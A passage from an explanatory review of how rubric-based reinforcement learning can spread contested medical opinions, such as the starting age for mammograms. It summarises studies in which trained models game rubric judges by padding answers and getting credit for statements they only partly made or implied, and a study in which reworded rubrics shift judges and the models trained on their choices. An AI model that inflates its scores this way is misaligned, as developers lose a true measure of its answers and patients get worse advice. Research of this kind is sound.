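Reducing the disputed criterion from 7 points to 1 changes which answers training favours, from the two that say 40 to the two that ask about family history. The criterion still has some influence, because the answers that say 40 keep an average advantage of 0.32, down from 0.92.

Training has the strongest effect on rare answers. If seven of eight otherwise identical answers say 40 and the eighth says 50, which the rubric rewards, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If all eight say 40, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the group. A disputed criterion can therefore change the model's advice only if the model already gives both kinds of advice at least occasionally.

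### Three ways an opinion could spread

An opinion that changes the answers to one training prompt could spread in three directions, and the evidence for them differs.

| Route | Mammogram example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| To similar prompts | A woman of 44 asks the same question in her own words | Good for opinions in general, none for a single criterion |
| To prompts with no such criterion | A man of 45 asks about prostate screening | Moderate within one set of related questions, none across subjects |
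| To other models | Another developer reuses the rubric, or trains on the first model's answers | Moderate for training on answers; for reused rubrics, only the reuse itself is documented |

The best evidence on the first two routes comes from *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). Liu, Xu and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and kept those on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They trained three open models on rephrased versions of half the questions, varying the share of training answers that matched one group's majority from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%.

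All the models first learned by imitating the chosen answers (supervised fine-tuning). Some then went through GRPO, direct preference optimisation (DPO), or both. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

For each model, Liu and colleagues took the answers that matched either group's majority and calculated the share that matched the first group's. The table shows how far this share was from an even split (50%), in percentage points, for the training answers and for the models' answers, averaged over all the mixtures, models and training methods.

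| Groups compared | Training answers | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political party | 27.3 | 35.5 | 21.2 |
| Education | 27.3 | 34.0 | 10.6 |
| Religion | 27.3 | 36.3 | 20.3 |

On the covered questions, the models' answers were more one-sided than their training data. On uncovered questions, their answers leaned the same way, but less strongly. This measure ignores direction, so chance alone would produce a score of a few points, and the effect for education may be small. Liu and colleagues also looked at direction and found that answers to uncovered questions shifted with the training mixture, mainly between 30% and 70%, and then levelled off.

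The questions not covered in training came from the same surveys and divided the same two groups. A model trained on a hundred questions answered as Democrats would answer them could learn the general pattern. One criterion about mammograms gives a model much less to generalise from, so it might have very little effect on advice about prostate screening.

Ordinary tests would probably not reveal a change in a model's opinions. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, performance on general tasks didn't vary systematically with the mixture of opinions.

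Studies of rubric training mostly measure whether skills spread, with mixed results. Ahmadi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on heart-related questions, first by imitation and then with GRPO. It reached 50.2% accuracy on 500 heart-related HealthBench examples it hadn't trained on, compared with 36.2% for the original model. In a pilot study of imitation alone, Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write 9,000 answers guided by the rubrics for 3,000 HealthBench questions, then trained a small model to copy them. Its score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but it made no lasting gain on 2,000 other questions. Even when scores on new questions rise, the model may only have learned something uncontroversial, such as asking for missing facts.

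Developers do pass rubrics on, which is the third route. Ahmadi and colleagues, mostly at the University of Oklahoma, used the medical rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues had generated from reference answers. If a reference answer contains a debatable dose, like the one for sodium bicarbonate, a model could therefore learn to recommend that dose even though its developers never saw the answer.

An opinion could spread further through the 119 general principles that Lyu and colleagues used to write rubrics for 16,872 new questions. Each rubric drew on an average of 22.9 principles, so the average principle influenced about 3,200 rubrics. A specific starting age would probably disappear when many rubrics are condensed into a principle, but a preference for caution could survive. For example, one principle is to avoid a definitive diagnosis, prognosis or dose in serious cases that need an in-person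 examination, though some doctors would want a more direct answer.

Nobody seems to have measured whether a second model adopts opinions from a reused rubric, but Liu and colleagues found that opinions can pass between models through their answers. They had pairs of models with opposite leanings answer questions from tests of common sense, general knowledge and arithmetic, then trained smaller models on those answers. Although no training question asked for an opinion, the smaller models differed in the same direction as the models they had learned from. A developer might therefore import a leaning even after removing every question about the disputed subject.

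### Gaining points without giving better answers

Training can also raise a rubric score without improving the answers, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the judges' verdicts but had no influence on training.

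At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria on which the model had just started to earn credit and calculated the share, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

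With the weak judge, the model increasingly earned points for things it hadn't done. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In another 35%, the answer only implied the required statement or left it unsupported, and in the rest it made a related statement instead.

The stronger judge solved only part of the problem. After a model received medical training with that judge, the panel preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when not using it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

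Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward additions too readily. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that checked for errors or things to avoid carried 8.6%. During training, the answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the team didn't train on rubrics with a different balance. The team also ran each combination of judge and subject only once, so chance may have affected the exact figures.

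*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) presents *ProRubric*, a method that addresses another possible cause, adding up points. The team trained Qwen3-4B with three random seeds on medical rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection that Mahmoud and colleagues also used. It then gave the models two scores: "coverage", based on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations, and "appropriateness", based on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which the team kept out of training.

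| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on added-up points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on summed rubric points raised coverage and cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. Shortening the answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged, so length wasn't the main cause.

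The team also tested the reward before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore omit the key advice, add one unnecessary detail and still receive a higher reward.

ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping alone, with the criteria's wording unchanged, recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, but the full method still left the model well below its starting point.

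In writing and dialogue, judges who saw no rubric preferred the models trained on summed points to the untrained ones, so these results don't show that rubric training makes answers worse in general. The appropriateness score also depends on judgements that HealthBench's physicians approved by majority vote, and a doctor who disagrees with those judgements might see a smaller decline.

Grouping can also give a contested criterion more influence. Suppose ProRubric put "recommends starting screening at 40" and "explains benefits and harms" in one group worth 12 points, and left the family history question in another worth 3.

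| Answer | Points added up | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A: start at 40, explains benefits and harms | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B: routine from 50, explains benefits and harms | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| C: explains that countries differ, explains benefits and harms, asks about family history | 0.53 | 0.20 |

Answers B and C lose their points for a good explanation because they don't recommend starting at 40. The disputed criterion now controls 12 points instead of 7. If the developer put it in its own group, the scores would stay as they were.

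### Meeting a criterion without adopting its opinion

A chatbot could learn to end every answer about breast health with "Screening should start at 40", even after advising a woman to wait until 50. A careless judge would give it the seven points, though its advice would make no more sense than before.

Another chatbot consistently recommends 40, gives good reasons, and still recommends 40 when the user asks for a one-sentence reply. This chatbot has adopted the opinion in the criterion, at least in its behaviour. A careful judge would confirm every point it earned, and Mahmoud and colleagues' measure of wrongly credited points would be zero. Many American doctors would call its answers excellent.

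The two problems therefore need different remedies. A stricter judge or a penalty for padding can stop the first chatbot from earning points for an empty phrase. For the second chatbot, a stricter judge only enforces the author's opinion more reliably, and RaRE can have the same effect.

A second measure from Mahmoud and colleagues comes closer to detecting adoption. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, collected ten answers to each prompt, and calculated how likely the same model was to write those answers with and without the rubric. A small difference means that, without the rubric, the model already answers much as it would with it. During training, this measure rose and fell closely with the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97).

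The team applied this measure to entire rubrics, so it mixes general skills with any opinions. But a researcher could put only "recommends starting screening at 40" in the instructions. If that instruction made less difference as training went on, the model would be moving towards that advice.

### Studies that come close to a direct test

No published experiment appears to have changed one contested criterion and measured the effect on a trained model, but several studies test part of this process.

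Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that plausible changes to a rubric's wording can shift a judge's preferences without lowering its benchmark score, and that models trained on the judge's choices acquire the same shift. This is the most direct evidence that wording can affect a model's later behaviour. But they tested changes to whole rubrics for helpfulness and harmlessness and trained the models with DPO, so the study can't show the effect of a single criterion under GRPO.

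A judge's own bias may also affect its scores. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) examined reward models, which learn to give each answer a single score. Nearly all of them, including those trained to reward truthfulness, scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones overall. The bias varied by topic, with left-leaning statements scoring higher on climate and labour unions, for example, and right-leaning ones scoring higher on taxes. These were older models that worked without written rubrics, so the finding only suggests how a judge might score answers when a criterion is open to interpretation.

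The closest thing to a pair of reversed criteria is in *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 9,453 prompts on subjects such as immigration and abortion and had a model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each. They labelled the supportive answer as preferred in one version of the data and swapped the labels in the other, leaving the texts unchanged.

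Training with DPO on labels that favoured support raised the average probability that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model would take a supportive position on immigration by 53 percentage points. Labels that favoured opposition moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, because it had started out more supportive. With PPO, an older form of reinforcement learning, the same probability changed by 0 points in one version and fell by 2 in the other. The PPO runs penalised the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, and a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

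Bhatia and colleagues tested whether training can reverse a model's position when thousands of examples favor the same side. A rubric usually provides a much less consistent signal, because its disputed criterion competes with criteria about accuracy, completeness and tone, and most other prompts in the training set don't mention the dispute.

### The case that other training matters more

Even if training on opinions changes a model's opinions, rubrics may contribute little. Before a model is trained with rubrics, it has already learned from an enormous amount of text and usually from many example answers. If most of that material recommends mammograms from age 40, a few criteria may make little difference.

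Bhatia and colleagues found some evidence that models pick up positions from their training data. When they fine-tuned the Llama model on real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on a different set of example answers left that probability almost unchanged and made the model more supportive of immigration. Further training on two widely used collections of preference data changed the model's positions only slightly, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same position and differed in style.

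Liu and colleagues also found that GRPO does not always undo earlier training. They began with models that already favoured one party's answers to different degrees and trained them further on new mixtures. For some of these models, no mixture restored an even split if the training sequence included GRPO. A second round of imitation could restore an even split from any starting point.

The way GRPO samples answers is another reason to doubt that training spreads the criterion author's opinion. If only one in a hundred of a model's answers would give 50, a group of eight will contain such an answer about 8% of the time. In all the other groups, a criterion that rewards 50 has no effect. A large medical training set may also include few questions about mammograms. If 20 of Mahmoud and colleagues' 12,500 medical prompts were about mammograms, they would make up 0.16% of the set.

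But this argument has gaps. Bhatia and colleagues didn't test GRPO or try to separate the effect of the original text from that of later training. Neither Liu and colleagues' GRPO runs nor the main runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the restraint seen with PPO may not apply. When Liu and colleagues mixed general tasks into the training data, the models still exaggerated the opinions in it.

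Rubrics can also affect earlier training. In Lyu and colleagues' pilot, the example answers came from a model that had been given the rubrics. A developer who finds that example answers shaped a model's views would still need to check what influenced those answers.

On this evidence, a rubric is more likely to strengthen or weaken a leaning than to create one. That still matters for contested criteria, because most of the models in the BMJ Best Practice study already leaned towards American guidance, and a criterion based on that guidance could easily strengthen the leaning. The change would be easy to miss, because the model would only be giving familiar advice more often.

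### A test with mirrored criteria

Researchers could settle much of this question by training three copies of one model on rubrics that differ in a single opinion. The training prompts could include 300 questions about mammograms for women in their forties, mixed with 10,000 other medical prompts. On the mammogram questions, the first copy would earn seven points for a response that "recommends starting screening at 40", and the second would earn seven points for one that "says that routine screening starts at 50". The third copy's rubrics would leave this criterion out. The prompts, the judge and all the other criteria would stay the same.

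Researchers would first have to check that the untrained model gives both ages often enough for GRPO to compare them. They should also train each copy several times, because two runs on identical data can differ by chance.

The test questions would be absent from training and would cover the routes separately.

| Test question | What a difference between the first two copies would mean |
|---|---|
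| New wordings of the mammogram question | The opinion spread to similar prompts |
| When to start prostate or bowel cancer screening | It spread to other screening decisions |
| Whether to take a statin at a low risk of heart disease | It became a more general preference for early treatment |
| The maximum dose of a common drug | Something other than the opinion changed |

Doctors would record what each answer recommends, without knowing which copy wrote it or judging whether the advice is good. If the copies' recommendations split roughly evenly, about 400 answers from each would be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points, before allowing for variation between training runs. Some questions should make the model choose between two short pieces of advice, so that it can't satisfy both sides with a long answer.

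To test the third route, the researchers could ask the first two copies arithmetic questions, train a smaller model on each copy's answers, and then ask the smaller models about mammograms. They could also repeat the main experiment with the disputed criterion worth one point, with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That would show whether lowering the weight of a doubtful criterion keeps the model from adopting its author's opinion.

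If the copies differed only on mammograms, a developer could fix the problem by reviewing the criteria on that subject. If they also differed on prostate screening or statins, reviewing the criteria on those subjects wouldn't be enough, because the opinion would have come from a rubric about something else. If the copies gave the same advice everywhere, the developer would do better to look for the source of the model's opinions in its earlier training.
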